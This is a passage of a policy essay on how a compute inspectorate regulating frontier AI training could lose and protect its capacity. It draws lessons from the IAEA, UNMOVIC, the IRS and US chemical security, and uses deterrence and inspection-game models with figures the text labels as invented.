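Iraq shows how fast inspections can restart once the host country admits inspectors. According to the Acronym Institute, American and British bombing in December 1998 effectively ended the work of the UN Special Commission, which had been looking for Iraq's banned weapons. A year later the Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, which had no access to Iraq for almost three years. It took over the old commission's archives, trained a roster of experts it could call up when needed, and had secure funding from Iraqi oil sales under UN control.

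On 16 September 2002 Iraq said that inspectors could return without conditions. UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) describes the following weeks as a period of intense preparation. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November, and Iraq accepted it five days later. The first inspections took place on 27 November, 19 days after the vote.

The operation then grew quickly. Within about three months, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice (UNMOVIC, 2003). Including the IAEA's nuclear inspections, the total by mid-March was 750 inspections at 550 sites (Congressional Research Service, 2003). An early 2003 account published by Sanctions and Security (2020) lists more than 100 UNMOVIC inspectors in Iraq, 58 support staff, eight helicopters, a headquarters in Baghdad and an office in Mosul.

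Old records probably saved UNMOVIC a lot of time. The UN already knew about all but 44 of UNMOVIC's 350 sites. Inspectors also had two reports from 1999 that listed unanswered questions about Iraq's weapons programmes, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq's new declaration answered few of them. An inspectorate without an archive would have had to spend its first months working out where to go and what to ask.

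The inspectors couldn't make up for the four missing years as quickly. Most of the old questions stayed open because Iraq hadn't supplied documents, witnesses or physical evidence to settle them. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors could finish.

The restart also depended on conditions that few inspectorates will have. All 15 members of the Security Council voted for the resolution, and the United States was openly threatening war. The resolution gave inspectors new powers, including the right to stop vehicles and aircraft from moving around a site, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* traces the power to go anywhere at any time to the 1991 war, and describes that power as an unlikely model for future inspections.

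The IAEA also has trained inspectors and decades of records on Iran, but most sites there remain closed to them. Preparation therefore can't secure a host's consent, though it affects how fast inspections restart once the host agrees.

### Where AI is different

| Inspectorate | Main loss | Speed | Effect on detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax service | Money, then staff | Eight years of cuts, then 36% of examination and collection staff in 15 months | Audit rate for individuals fell from 0.9% to 0.25% (tax years 2010–2019) | About 2,000 hired by January 2026 |
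| US chemical security | Legal authority | One day, followed by most of the staff in 2025 | About 160 inspections missed a month | None by September 2026 |
| IAEA in Iran | Access | In steps from 2021, then almost all at once in June 2025 | Whereabouts of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium unknown | Only Bushehr in the latest quarter |
| UN in Iraq | Access | Within days in 1998 | Almost four years without inspections | First inspection 19 days after the UN vote |

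Most of the differences between these cases and AI make a compute regulator's job harder. A chip works in any building with enough power, cooling and network equipment, and buyers can resell it through ordinary dealers. A centrifuge is much less useful alone. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran's three enrichment plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 linked groups, about 160 per group, and every group needed uranium gas and special piping.

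Uranium also leaves physical traces. In 2021 the agency took environmental samples at an Iranian plant and found particles enriched to 63%, slightly above the declared level (IAEA). Chips, by contrast, may hold no evidence of a training run once it ends and someone deletes the logs.

A compute regulator would have one advantage over the IAEA, because AI chip manufacturers' sales records would survive a gap in the registry. Iran makes its own centrifuge parts, so nobody outside the country has a second set of production records.

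The growth of the chip stock is a bigger problem. The IAEA has lost track of Iran's uranium, but it knows roughly how much it is looking for, and the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the plants known to have been making more. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a registry that stopped for the same 17 months would be missing about 73% of it by the end. Even a gap of three to four weeks, which the agency thought in 2022 that it could tolerate, would leave 5% to 7% unrecorded.

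The same growth would remove much of the advantage that UNMOVIC had in Iraq. The chips in a four-year-old registry would supply less than 3% of the world's AI computing power. Some of the addresses would still be useful, since owners often put new chips into existing buildings, but inspectors would have to find most of the capacity again. The list of chemical plants goes out of date far more slowly. On the estimate above, it took 37 months to fall 37% behind, while a chip registry would fall that far behind in about six months.

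Tax enforcement differs mainly in that violations found late can still be remedied. If an auditor finds unpaid tax three years afterwards, the IRS can still collect it with interest. An inspector who finds an illegal training run three years late can fine the company, but by then it may have used the model for years, or someone may have copied it. The IRS can also miss most small cheats and still collect enough revenue overall. A regulator that limits frontier training has only a handful of companies to watch, and missing one could defeat the purpose of the limit.

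## What lost capacity does to deterrence and to trust between states

A regulator can lose inspectors without any company breaking the rules, as long as companies still expect it to catch them. A breach doesn't pay if

gain < detection probability × chance of punishment × penalty

The detection probability is the chance that the regulator finds the breach within a stated period, here a year. The chance of punishment is the chance that every later step succeeds, from proving the breach to winning any appeal. The product of the terms on the right is the penalty a company should expect on average.

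### When a breach starts to pay

Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €300 million from a training run above the legal limit. Each inspection has a 20% chance of finding the breach, and the regulator imposes the maximum fine in half of the cases it detects. That fine is €1.5 billion, or 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act. Apart from the 3%, these figures are invented.

With four visits a year, the company escapes all of them 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so the detection probability is 59%.

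| Visits a year | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | €443 million | No |
| 3 | 49% | €366 million | No |
| 2 | 36% | €270 million | Yes |
| 1 | 20% | €150 million | Yes |

The invented inspectorate visits each site four times a year with 300 inspectors and about twice a year when it has fallen to 156. The company breaks even at about 2.3 visits a year, which take a little over 170 inspectors. In the main example, the inspectorate doesn't fall to that level until about a year after its funding returns, and it then stays below it until some time in the third year. A minister who checked during the hiring freeze would have found that deterrence still worked.

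A shortage of lawyers can have the same effect. Even with all 300 inspectors in place, the breach becomes worthwhile if the chance of punishment drops from 50% to below 34%.

In this example the company keeps its €300 million even when it pays the fine. If the regulator could also make it withdraw the model and lose the whole gain, two visits a year would be just enough to deter it. The company's 82% chance of keeping €300 million would be worth €246 million on average, less than the expected fine of €270 million.

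The table also assumes that each visit has an independent 20% chance of finding illegal chips. If the chips are in an undeclared building, inspectors could visit the declared one four times and miss them every time. A company that knows it has a good hiding place will therefore act on a much lower chance of being caught than 59%.

### When companies adapt

The calculation so far assumes that inspections, like rain, happen with a fixed probability. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to estimate the chance of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also think about what drivers will do.

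A simple inspection game shows what difference this makes. Each month, the regulator decides whether to visit and the company decides whether to breach, without knowing the other's choice. In the game, a visit always finds a breach, and the company then expects to pay €750 million (half of €1.5 billion). The company gains from a breach only if the chance of a visit is below 40%. If a visit costs €100,000 and catching a breach is worth €2 million to the regulator, a visit is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 5%.

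If companies always complied, the regulator would stop visiting to save money, and companies would then start to breach the limits. The only equilibrium is for the regulator to visit 40% of the time and companies to breach 5% of the time, because neither side can then do better by changing its own behavior.

If the fine doubles, the regulator needs to visit only 20% of the time, but the company still breaches 5% of the time, because that rate depends on the regulator's costs. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this the paradox of the classical model and argues that it disappears in finite populations. If the cost of a visit doubles instead, perhaps because the regulator has fewer inspectors, the breach rate doubles to 10%. And if the regulator has too few staff to visit 40% of the time, as the original fine requires, the company breaches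 every month.

The paradox arises only if the regulator decides each month whether a visit is worth the money. If it instead commits to visiting slightly more than 40% of the time, and can prove that it draws lots fairly, the company has a reason to comply every month. A larger fine is then useful again, because it lets the regulator commit to fewer visits. This version also fits experience better. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on such commitments, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

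A regulator with a limited number of visits can't keep this up indefinitely. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has to spread a few visits over a longer period while the other side counts them. If n months and m visits are left, the inspector should draw lots so that

chance of a visit this month = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i months out of n. The factor b is the loss from being caught divided by the gain from getting away with it. For the company above, b is 1.5, because its loss if caught is €450 million, the expected fine minus its gain of €300 million.

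If the inspector commits to this schedule, the company complies while any visits remain and breaches once they run out, for example when the inspectorate uses up its travel budget in October. With four visits for 12 months, the chance of a visit in the first month is 27%, and the chance that the visits run out with at least a month to go is 32%. With two visits, these figures are 14% and 64%. Halving the number of visits therefore doubles the chance that the company gets a month with no risk of a visit, which is long enough for the 29-day training run calculated earlier.

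### Evidence that inspections change behaviour

The best evidence that companies respond to inspections comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, and there was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

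A larger federal trial by the same researchers first suggested a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes 13,251 hazardous workplaces entered in a lottery for inspections between 2001 and 2010. Inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries over four years, though the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The true effect may be larger, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison group within three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a 9% reduction, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the five years after each inspection.

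Even a 9% fall is modest, and it may be a poor guide to compute enforcement. These studies measure what happens at workplaces that inspectors have visited, but deterrence also has to work on companies that have not yet been inspected. Employers also have their own reasons to prevent injuries, so an inspector may help just by pointing out a danger they had overlooked. That kind of help would not change the behavior of a company that is deliberately hiding 12,000 chips.

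Criminologists have studied the threat of being caught more directly. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews their work and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. In Florida, for example, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18, but a careful study found hardly any drop in offending at that age. Abrupt losses of police have had clearer effects. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply. Studies also found substantial increases in crime after budget cuts or scandals reduced police activity in Cincinnati, New Jersey and Oregon.

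In the deterrence formula, halving the detection probability has the same effect as halving the fine, so the hypothetical regulator could offset the fall to two visits by raising its maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 3.4%. Nagin's evidence suggests this would work less well in practice. Companies may weigh a fine more carefully than teenage offenders do, but a regulator shouldn't count on higher fines to replace its inspectors.

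Certainty matters more partly because an arrest can damage a person's standing whatever the court decides. Similarly, a company could lose customers as soon as inspectors found a breach. If discovery alone cost the company in the example €100 million, the expected cost of a breach with two visits would rise from €270 million to €306 million, just enough to deter it.

Nagin also stresses that offenders have to be punished at least some of the time. In one experiment, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short but almost certain jail term.

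The evidence on policing may overstate what inspectors can do. Nagin argues that police deter crime mainly by being visible, and in Denmark fraud rose less than robbery after the arrests. A hidden training run is closer to fraud, since a company plans it in advance and carries it out in private. Nagin's argument also implies that arrests measure deterrence poorly, because they leave out the crimes people decided not to commit. BIS's record penalties likewise leave out the violations it deterred.

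### States have to find out in time

A state that has paused its own AI development needs to learn that its rival is cheating while it can still respond, whereas a regulator can fine a company years after a breach. If the state doesn't expect to find out in time, it may refuse to pause at all, since, as Baker and colleagues note, restraint by one side alone could put that side at a strategic disadvantage.

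Four visits a year leave an average gap of 91 days, long enough for three 29-day training runs in a row. Two visits leave 182 days, long enough for six. If visits fall on random dates and each visit made during a run has a 20% chance of finding it, inspectors catch a 29-day run before it ends about 6% of the time with four visits a year and 3% with two. The 59% in the company example was higher because inspectors had a whole year to find the breach. Even a 90-day run would be caught only 18% of the time with four visits and 10% with two.

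Even with monthly visits, which would take 900 inspectors, a regulator would have only about a 17% chance of catching the 29-day run in time.

States therefore need cameras, logs or hardware that report between inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the danger that a state could suddenly defect from an agreement that relies on verification alone. If the checks worked almost in real time, the state would have to complete its decisive move quickly, perhaps within hours.

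The end of a training run may not be the deadline, because a state still has to turn its new model into an advantage. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much time there is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that both pause frontier development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly starts again at the beginning of the pause, it overtakes the leader after 12 months. The leader has to detect the programme within this response window, and its chance of doing so is

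1 − e^(−m × w)

where m is the average number of findings a month and w is the length of the window in months.

Gan values cooperation at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and the open race that follows detection at 1.0. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than cooperating once p exceeds about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring as the threshold requires, which is more than three times what they would be willing to pay for in Gan's example.

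The window also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months, and the window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Detecting a secret programme within a shorter window takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never reach one if it costs twice as much. A two-month delay before the leader can restart its own programme shortens the agreement to 10.9 months.

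Suppose the secret programme occupies one site and the invented inspectorate makes four random visits a year, each with a 20% chance of finding it. That produces an average of 0.067 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating for the first two years in Gan's example, leaving aside the cost. If the inspectorate can make only two visits a year, the rate falls to 0.033, which is just above the 0.032 needed at the start of the pause but below the 0.037 needed six months later.

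The dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the values for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide two of the most important. The example also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though the leader in his simulation still reaches the final capability level first. The more robust point is that an inspectorate of constant size becomes less adequate as chips accumulate. If the two countries had equal compute, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and the example wouldn't support an agreement.

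### What a clean report is worth

Inspections that find nothing can also change what a state believes. In an invented example that ignores false alarms, one country thinks there is a 10% chance that another is cheating, and inspectors have a 59% chance of detecting any cheating within a year. After one year without findings, the first country should lower its estimate to about 4%, and after three years to 0.8%. If the inspectors' chance of detection is 36%, the estimates are 7% and 2.8%. An inspectorate that has lost half its staff can publish the same clean reports as before, but a rival has less reason to be reassured by them.

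A country might instead rely on the other's domestic regulator to control companies there, but it would then have to judge whether that regulator still works. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. It covers detection but doesn't specify what response would deter a violation.

Published staff numbers and budgets matter to foreign governments. If inspection visits suddenly fell by half, a rival couldn't easily tell whether the government was short of money or had something to hide. A cautious rival might prepare for the worse possibility by planning to restart its own AI training.

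### What a funded inspectorate signals

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, by spending money up front that they can't recover, or tie their hands, by ensuring they will be worse off if they back down later.

Funding an inspectorate is mainly a sunk-cost signal of commitment to the limits, so it is convincing only if a government that planned to cheat wouldn't pay for it. At the IAEA's cost per inspector, 300 inspectors would cost about €187 million a year. A government that didn't care about the limits would probably spend that money on something else, but one that believed a secret lead in AI was worth tens of billions would find it worth paying to hide its cheating.

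A government could tie its hands by signing a treaty that gives foreign inspectors permanent access, or by passing a law that obliges the regulator to publish every refusal. Such promises place little burden on an honest government, but one that breaks them has to expel inspectors or violate its own law in public. In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands do better on average but run a greater risk of war, because they find it harder to back down. A government that had promised to resume frontier training after any detected breach might feel obliged to do so after a false alarm.

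Annual funding weakens the promise in both respects. The government has sunk only one year's costs, and it can abandon the inspectorate by failing to pass a budget, without leaving the agreement. This can happen even if politicians don't oppose the inspectorate, as when the American chemical-security programme lapsed despite overwhelming support in the House.

A foreign government has to consider how likely this is over the whole life of an agreement. Gan's test case, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, proposes that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. If each annual budget had a 90% chance of passing in full (an invented figure), the chance of all five passing would be 59%. A multi-year appropriation would be more convincing, especially since the invented inspectorate needs two years to train a recruit. A later legislature could still repeal it, but would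 have to do so openly.

### Does a small staff matter?

Some people think a regulator of frontier AI needs few staff because it has few companies to watch. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who wants the EU's AI Office to focus on the most capable models, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. A few early, well-chosen cases might therefore achieve more than hundreds of routine visits.

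Research on targeting supports this view. According to Nagin, 3% of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police, and crime calls fell by 6% to 13% in an experiment that roughly doubled patrols at such places. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that American safety inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by choosing workplaces better.

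The depleted inspectorate could try something similar with its 156 inspectors, who can make about 1,040 visits a year. If they visited the 50 largest sites every month, the detection probability there would be 93% and the expected penalty nearly €700 million. The other 450 sites would get about one visit a year each, so a company that could earn the same €300 million at one of them would gain by breaking the rules.

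Other sources can also raise the chance of detection. In the earlier example of an undeclared building, the regulator had a 39% chance of hearing about it from an employee, even after tips became less likely. If tips and visits fail independently, adding this source to two visits raises the probability of detection from 36% to 61%, slightly more than four visits achieve alone.

This argument is good for limits that only the largest developers could break, and only at sites the regulator already knows. It is weaker for hidden sites and for training spread over many small ones. Someone still has to investigate the tips, and targeting depends on good records, which a shrinking regulator may also be losing.

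Another objection is that political will matters more than headcount. After a riot and a federal investigation, Cincinnati police made fewer arrests for minor offences, and crime rose even though the city still had a police force. The long pause in BIS's additions to its Entity List seems to be another example. Research on verification often assumes political will. Scher and Thiergart, for example, assume leaders are firmly committed to cooperation.

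In the deterrence formula, political will mostly affects the chance that the regulator punishes a breach it has found. With two visits a year, the regulator could deter the company again by raising that chance from 50% to 56%, without hiring more inspectors. With one visit, it would have to punish every breach it found just to make the company break even. With fewer than one, even that would not deter the company at the current maximum fine. Political will can therefore make up for moderate losses of staff, but not for severe ones. Extra inspectors also achieve very little if leaders never punish anyone.

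Perhaps the most reassuring argument is that a regulator's reputation can outlast its capacity. The chance of detection that companies expect deters them from a breach, and they may be slow to notice a decline in capacity. Suppose that each year their estimate of the number of visits moves halfway towards the true number. In the main example, the estimate would fall from four visits to a low of about 2.4, still above the break-even point of 2.3. The inspectorate would recover before any company realised that a breach would have paid.

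If the freeze lasted four years instead of two, 20% of the inspectors would leave in each of the third and fourth years, instead of 10%. Only about 123 would remain at the end, and the companies' estimate would have fallen to about 2.1 visits, below the break-even point. The delay would then hurt the regulator, because companies would also be slow to notice its recovery. A large company with many sites could learn much faster by counting its own visits, and foreign governments have intelligence services to find out. The workplace studies give some support for lasting effects, since inspections reduced injuries for five years, but that could be because employers had fixed their machines.

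### What evidence would decide between these views

A regulator could test whether a small staff is enough by making some visits at random, including to small sites and companies it doesn't suspect. If inspectors found hardly any breaches on these visits over several years, the regulator could safely concentrate on the largest developers. It would also need to test its ability to find undeclared sites, for example by asking a cooperative company to set up a cluster without telling the inspectors where it was.

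Case records could help show whether weak enforcement comes from a lack of capacity or a lack of political will. If tips wait months for an investigator, the regulator needs more staff. If investigators finish their files but the minister doesn't act on them, hiring more investigators won't help. If decisions speed up within weeks of a change in leadership while staffing stays the same, a lack of will was probably the main constraint.

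To study reputation, researchers would need to ask companies each year how likely they think detection is, and compare the answers with the actual number of visits. They would also need a measure of breaches that doesn't depend on the number of inspectors. For example, they could keep a fixed random sample of sites under full inspection throughout the cuts. Otherwise, a regulator with fewer inspectors would find fewer breaches, and companies might appear to be behaving better. Nagin is most convinced by studies of sudden changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime, so an unplanned budget lapse that affected some regions but not others would be especially useful.

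Similar evidence about states will be harder to collect, because there are few agreements to compare and a government that has begun to doubt its rival will probably keep its preparations secret.

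## Ways to protect capacity, and what they cost

A regulator can lose its budget, its staff, its legal powers or its access to sites, and no single safeguard covers all of these.

### Approving money years ahead

A legislature can protect a regulator from annual budget fights by approving its money early. Under a 2009 law, the US Congress funds veterans' medical care a year in advance. Because of this, veterans' hospitals stayed open when much of the government shut down for 16 days in October 2013. The office that handles veterans' disability claims, which then depended on ordinary annual funding, sent more than 7,000 employees home.

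Funding a compute inspectorate in advance would mainly prevent hiring freezes. With two years' funding in hand, the invented inspectorate could start a class of recruits knowing it could pay them all through training. The drawback is that legislators would find it harder to move the money if priorities changed. They could still take it back, as Congress did with about half of the tax service's ten-year funding. Multi-year funding therefore protects a regulator better from deadlock and neglect than from determined opponents.

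### Charging the industry

Fees on regulated companies can replace most of a regulator's public funding. By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover about 100% of its budget, excluding some activities, from applicants and licence holders, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The NRC requested $971.5 million for fiscal year 2026, of which just over $152 million was excluded, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). That left about $819 million, or 84%, for the industry to pay.

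Part of this comes from charging $337 an hour for licensing and inspection work. At that rate, a data centre visit that takes 15 inspector-days would cost the company about $40,000. The invented inspectorate's 2,000 visits a year would bring in about $81 million, well under half of the €187 million it would need at the IAEA's cost per inspector. An annual charge on chips could raise the whole sum instead. Spread over the world's AI chips in January 2026, that would be about €12 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, a tiny amount for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The income would also grow with the stock of chips.

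Fees change who pays, but politicians can still decide how much the regulator gets. When the nuclear regulator proposed its fees in March 2026, it had to base them on its budget request because Congress hadn't passed a full-year budget. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the final rule also put fixed caps on some service fees to carry out an executive order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group that generally supports fee reform, had opposed caps on major licensing reviews and doubted they would make the regulator more efficient. Developers of advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour for certain work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. If a review costs more than the fee, someone else has to cover the difference.

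A common objection to fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay it, and drug regulation offers some evidence on this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992, and fees now fund roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. In return, it agrees to review deadlines that it negotiates with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees, and a compute regulator could charge fees without negotiating deadlines.

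A compute regulator would also be vulnerable because few companies would pay for it. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget, any one of them could remove 20% of it by moving its chips abroad. The legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the charge in law, applying it to every large owner of chips and keeping a reserve.

New York may soon test whether industry fees can fund AI regulation. Its Department of Financial Services says it oversees more than 3,000 institutions and is fully funded by the companies it regulates. The RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a new office in the department the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird reported in January 2026, before the governor signed the final text, that the department would also charge fees under the act.

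### Sharing the cost among states

Members usually fund an international inspectorate through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by a formula. These spread the cost and don't depend on one parliament, but no one can force a large state to pay.

Members must pay their IAEA dues within 30 days of the agency's request or by the first day of the financial year, whichever is later, according to the IAEA. In May 2026, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), which called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. A month later, the agency's head said it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid that year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation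 of the IAEA* (2026).

The agency was still working in November, when it reported to its board on Iran, but its cash shortages keep recurring. In September 2023 its members owed it more than €200 million, and its head warned that he might be unable to pay salaries in a month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He recalled a similar crisis in 1995. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) records another warning in November 2025.

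The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column by two former officials. The only penalty is the loss of a member's vote once it is more than two years in arrears. The former officials argue that this has prevented long defaults, but a state can still disrupt a year's inspections by paying late without losing its vote.

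The IAEA's secretariat has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and EU members support it in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*. If the two largest contributors paid nothing, everyone else paid in January, and the agency spent evenly over the year, its money would run out around 20 July. The reserve would fund the agency for another month, which would help if a contributor paid late but not if it refused to pay.

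The director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, said it had already used up an €8 million reserve, equal to about five weeks' spending, and would pause operational activities in December 2026 (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). In November the organisation lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An outside expert said that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026, which would leave a gap of €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the shortfall.

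Germany then gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but for specific purposes such as training and the mission in Syria. Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* reports that the money can't cover the shortfall in the operating budget and the organisation may suspend its activities from 1 January 2027. Voluntary money also gives donors a say in what an inspectorate does. The APLN column raises the same concern about the IAEA, which came to rely more on such gifts as its main contributors kept the regular budget flat. If prices rose 3.8% a year, a flat budget would lose 17% of its buying power in five years.

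A United Nations accounting rule made arrears worse by requiring the organization to credit members for unspent funds, even if it had never received the money. In mid-2026 the General Assembly began a four-year trial under which the UN returns only money it has received, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). Earlier that year, members owed $2.8 billion in dues, including $2.04 billion owed by the United States, according to the United Nations.

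A compute inspectorate would probably have the same two main contributors, which also control most of the chips it would inspect. Either could slow inspections by paying late. A treaty could cap each state's share of the budget at, say, 10%, but smaller states would then pay more to inspect richer ones. Members could also fund an endowment at the start. To yield €187 million a year indefinitely at a return of 4% above inflation, it would need about €4.7 billion, and governments may not want to commit that much to an untested organisation.

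### Reserve staff and tours of duty

A reserve keeps former inspectors and outside specialists available in case of a hiring freeze or a sudden demand for visits. If the invented inspectorate, at its low point of 156 inspectors, called up 100 reservists for 50 days each, it would gain 5,000 inspector-days, as many as 50 full-time inspectors provide. That would bring it to the equivalent of 206 inspectors, above the 170 or so it needs to deter the company in the earlier example. If each reservist also trained for 20 days a year, the inspectorate would have to pay for 2,000 days of work, roughly nine full-time salaries, even in years when it called none of them up.

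Those training days matter because reservists get out of practice, as the returning military surgeons did. The inspectors who returned to Iraq in 2002 had a trained roster to draw on. The UN Secretary-General also keeps a list of experts, nominated by states, who can investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons. When Syria asked for such an investigation in March 2013, most of the team came from the OPCW's own staff, who did similar work every day. Negotiations over access kept them out of the country until August, but they reported within four weeks of the sarin attack on Ghouta on 21 August. A reserve probably works best alongside a permanent inspectorate, which can supply experienced leaders for each team.

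Many reservists would work for AI companies, since that is where people keep up their skills. An inspectorate would have to keep them away from their employers' sites, and from those of close competitors, whose secrets they could pass to their employers. Fewer reservists would therefore be available for each visit than are on the roster.

Tours of duty help with recruitment but guarantee regular departures. The OPCW limits tenure to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that this causes a brain drain. If the invented inspectorate had the same limit, and the two years of training counted towards it, each recruit would provide at most five years of full service. The inspectorate would have to hire at least 60 people a year to keep 300 trained inspectors. Short tours make more sense for machine-learning engineers, who arrive with most of the skills they need.

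### Written procedures and archives

Documents protect a regulator from losing what its staff know. They require little, mainly time that experienced people would otherwise spend inspecting. If each of the 300 inspectors spent three of their 100 field days a year on case notes and manuals, the inspectorate would give up 900 field days a year, enough for 60 visits.

When the United States tried to resume making a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The problem helped delay the warhead's refurbishment by at least a year. Even a complete manual might not have been enough, because the original material depended on an impurity that its makers didn't know about. Engineers learned this only after they had recreated the old process and the product was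 faulty.

An inspectorate can test its manuals by having a new team repeat an old inspection from the file alone. If the team reaches a different conclusion, the file lacks something important. Keeping a second copy of the archive abroad or with another agency would protect the records if the government closed the office, but it would also give thieves another place to steal trade secrets.

### Software in place of inspectors

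Automated analysis can reduce the number of people needed to review images and records, which helps during a hiring freeze. The preparatory organisation for the nuclear test ban treaty has a monitoring system with 337 facilities, many of which send data continuously to Vienna. Computers list possible events, then analysts remove false ones and add some the computers missed. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But because the treaty isn't in force, the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site.

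False alarms can use up much of the labour that software saves. As an invented example, suppose a program checks the power and job records of 500 data centres every week and wrongly flags 1% of the records from compliant sites. That produces about 260 false alarms a year. If each takes three inspector-days to resolve, they occupy about eight inspectors, or 39 at an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that five sites each break the rules for four weeks and the program catches 80% of those weeks. The resulting 16 correct alarms would make up about 6% of all alarms at the lower error rate and 1% at the higher one. Inspectors who find nothing behind 99 alarms in 100 may stop taking alarms seriously.

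The regulator also has to maintain the software. New chips use different amounts of power and produce different logs, so engineers would have to retest the software for each generation, and engineers are the staff a regulator finds hardest to keep. A company that learns what triggers an alarm can adjust its records to avoid one. Random checks by inspectors would reveal some of the software's errors, but the regulator has to keep enough inspectors to do the checks.

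### What a law can protect

Establishing an office by statute, as a pending bill would do for the American testing centre, makes it harder to close but does much less to protect its staff or independence.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, was established by statute and draws its money from the Federal Reserve rather than the annual budget. In 2025 its new leadership nevertheless told staff to stop most of their work, then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of 1,700 employees. Lawsuits delayed the dismissals. The same year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

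A law could better protect a compute regulator by setting duties that outsiders can check, such as making a minimum number of random visits a year and publishing staff numbers, refusals and test results. Courts could then order a reluctant government to comply, though a case might take years. Minimums can also become outdated or encourage quick, shallow visits, so lawmakers would need to revise them.

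### Can a regulator last too long?

Some people will worry more that nobody will be able to close the inspectorate once it is no longer needed. Limits on compute may become pointless if algorithms improve so much that dangerous models need few chips, or if the models being restricted turn out to be safe. The inspectors would then have a personal interest in finding new work for the inspectorate.

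The best-known evidence for this worry comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 organisations that he identified within the US government of 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973, so only about 0.3% disappeared each year on average. Kaufman suggested several reasons, including protection by statute, allies in congressional committees, and employees and outside groups with something to lose.

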